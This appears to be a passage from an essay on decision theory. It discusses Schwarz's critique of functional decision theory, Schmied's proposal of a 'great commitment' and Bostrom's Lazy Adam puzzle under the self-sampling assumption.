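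Schwarz suggests that Gwen could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which might easily have been true. This would avoid both impossible suppositions and MacAskill's objection that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. It also makes the theory look much more like one about which dispositions are good to have.

Defenders say that agents with the functional theory's dispositions end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents are compared. Among people who have already received a threat, or can already see what is in the boxes, causal theorists do better. Functional theorists may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. An engineer designing a successful agent would take that into account, but she would also have to know what the agent would encounter.

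His example is Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon puts in the million only if she expects that the person would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new case, including functional theorists. If the demon is also 99% accurate, someone disposed to take one box in the original problem gets $11,000 on average, and someone disposed to take both gets $991,000. The one-box disposition costs $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge and gains $979,000 in Newcomb's problem. If Gwen considers the two equally likely, she has no reason to bind herself to one box in advance.

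A reader objected that in everyday life people often reward those they judge trustworthy, and hardly ever meet demons like this one. That seems true, and it's a good reason to become trustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputations and one another, so most everyday cases aren't Newcomb problems. If the hitchhiker would find the shame of cheating the driver worse than losing $1,000, she will pay on either standard theory. The driver can foresee this and take her to the city. Schwarz would rather give agents such concerns than a new decision theory.

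An agent who judges whole plans can also do worse than one who chooses step by step. In a case Schwarz calls Middle Knowledge, Gwen can go through a left-hand door and collect $7. If she goes right, she must choose between a black box and a white one. A psychologist has worked out which she would choose and put $10 in that box and nothing in the other.

Suppose Gwen has no idea which box she would choose. The money is then equally likely to be in either box, so on the causal theory, the plan to go right and take the black box is worth $5, as is the plan to go right and take the white one. The best plan is to take the $7. But if she went right and then chose, she would find $10 in whichever box she took.

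### Theories of commitment

Followers of updateless and functional decision theories have argued with academic decision theorists about such cases for years without agreeing. Schmied proposes that the two groups are answering different questions. Academic decision theorists ask which choices are rational, while he thinks the people who discuss these theories on the online forum LessWrong are really asking how an agent should commit her later self, even to choices that will be irrational when she makes them.

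Schmied illustrates this with a predictor who threatens to reveal a victim's embarrassing secret unless she pays $100, and who makes the threat only if he expects her to pay. Everyone agrees that she should commit beforehand to refusing. Since many situations are like this, Schmied recommends a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. He claims that an agent who makes this commitment will act like a follower of functional decision theory, without having to believe that refusing is rational once the threat has arrived.

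This fits Schwarz's view that a person who has bound herself carries out a plan rather than choosing. In a related proposal, MacAskill applies causal decision theory separately to acts, rules and characters. Betraying one's partner in a prisoner's dilemma might then be the right act, even though the right character to have is a cooperative one. Schmied objects that dispositions formed in advance won't cover unanticipated situations. He also thinks MacAskill's proposal fails in counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin, because the agent now knows that heads was never possible.

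Schmied's own proposal doesn't fully match functional decision theory either, because from the causal point of view a commitment made today can influence only predictions that nobody has made yet. It comes too late for older predictions, as Gwen's late oath did. Schmied answers that nobody has been predicting people accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true in practice, but the predictor in the bomb case is long dead. If he died before Gwen committed herself, a causal theorist has no reason to make the commitment cover his prediction. An evidential theorist might still do so if Gwen had not yet looked in the boxes.

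It's also unclear whether people can commit themselves so firmly. Schmied compares the great commitment to telling oneself to get up early, and treats whether anyone would carry it out in front of a bomb as an empirical question. The oaths in the experiments prevented at most about a third of failures, even though little money was at stake. A predictor as good as the one in these stories would respond to what Gwen would actually do, however solemnly she had committed herself.

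Wei Dai replied that Schmied concedes too much by calling the later acts irrational. Dai would prefer an account on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one concerned with choice and one with commitment. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he goes further and argues that the full theory depends on metaphysical claims, which he thinks are true.

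Another reader asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 whenever he and someone else have $10 to divide. This would be a good commitment if the other person foresaw it and settled for $1. But if both make the same commitment, neither gets anything. The great commitment doesn't settle what they should do, because which commitment would have been good depends on what others have committed to.

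### Lazy Adam

Gwen's predictor studies her before he responds, but in one of the cases in Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, an intention seems to make a deer appear even though the deer knows nothing about it. Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They know that if they have a child, God will drive them out of Eden and they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. He then waits instead of hunting.

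His reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, which holds that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class. Here the class contains everyone who will ever live. Suppose a deer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing that morning, and that having a child would lead to two billion people in all. If the deer comes, there will only ever be two people, and Adam is certain to be one of the first two. If it doesn't, the chance that a random person is one of the first two is only one in a billion. The odds that a deer will come are therefore

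0.0001 × 1 : 0.9999 × 0.000000001, or about 100,000 to 1

Adam can be almost certain that he will get his dinner. Bostrom adds that the pair could likewise be almost certain that the queen of spades is on top of a pack of cards Adam has already shuffled, by intending to have a child unless it is. The order of the cards is already fixed when they form this intention, like the contents of Gwen's box.

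The intention has to be extremely firm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that, if no deer comes, Adam and Eve will lose their nerve and stay childless. Their backing out would also explain why Adam is one of the first two people, and it is about a hundred times as likely as the deer. He should then give the deer a probability of only about 1%, and be about 99% confident that no deer will come and they will back out.

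Adam's prior probability of forming the intention matters too. Suppose he and Eve will have no children unless he forms it, and that before considering his place in history he would have given it a probability of 0.2. Forming it would make a huge population very likely, so the fact that he is one of the first two people is strong evidence that he won't. His credence that he will form the intention falls to about 1 in 40,000, and his overall credence that a deer will appear is about 1 in 8,000. Bostrom makes the same point about a world government that plans to create vast numbers of people if nearby gamma-ray bursts occur. Anyone who accepts the self-sampling assumption should think it about as unlikely that the government will ever carry out the plan as that the bursts will fail to happen.

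Bostrom denies that Adam has any power over deer. Adam's intention is a sign that the deer will appear, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. An observer outside the reference class who knew everything Adam knows except "I am Adam" would still give the deer a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. Adam and the observer can both be reasonable because they have different information, though Adam may still be wrong.

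If Adam never forms the intention, Bostrom follows Lewis in working out what would have happened if he had, by considering the possible world most like ours in its laws and in its history up to that morning. In that world the deer are where they actually were, no law connects them with Adam's plans, and almost certainly no deer walks past. Adam can't use this argument to correct himself, because it relies on knowing that many people were born after him.

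Bostrom finds it deeply counterintuitive that Adam should expect the deer, and he develops a theory that lets agents use narrower reference classes. Under the original assumption, evidential decision theory recommends that Adam form the intention and stay in bed, if his resolve is firm enough. A causal theorist who is sure that the deer don't respond to Adam's intentions would instead tell him to get up and hunt.
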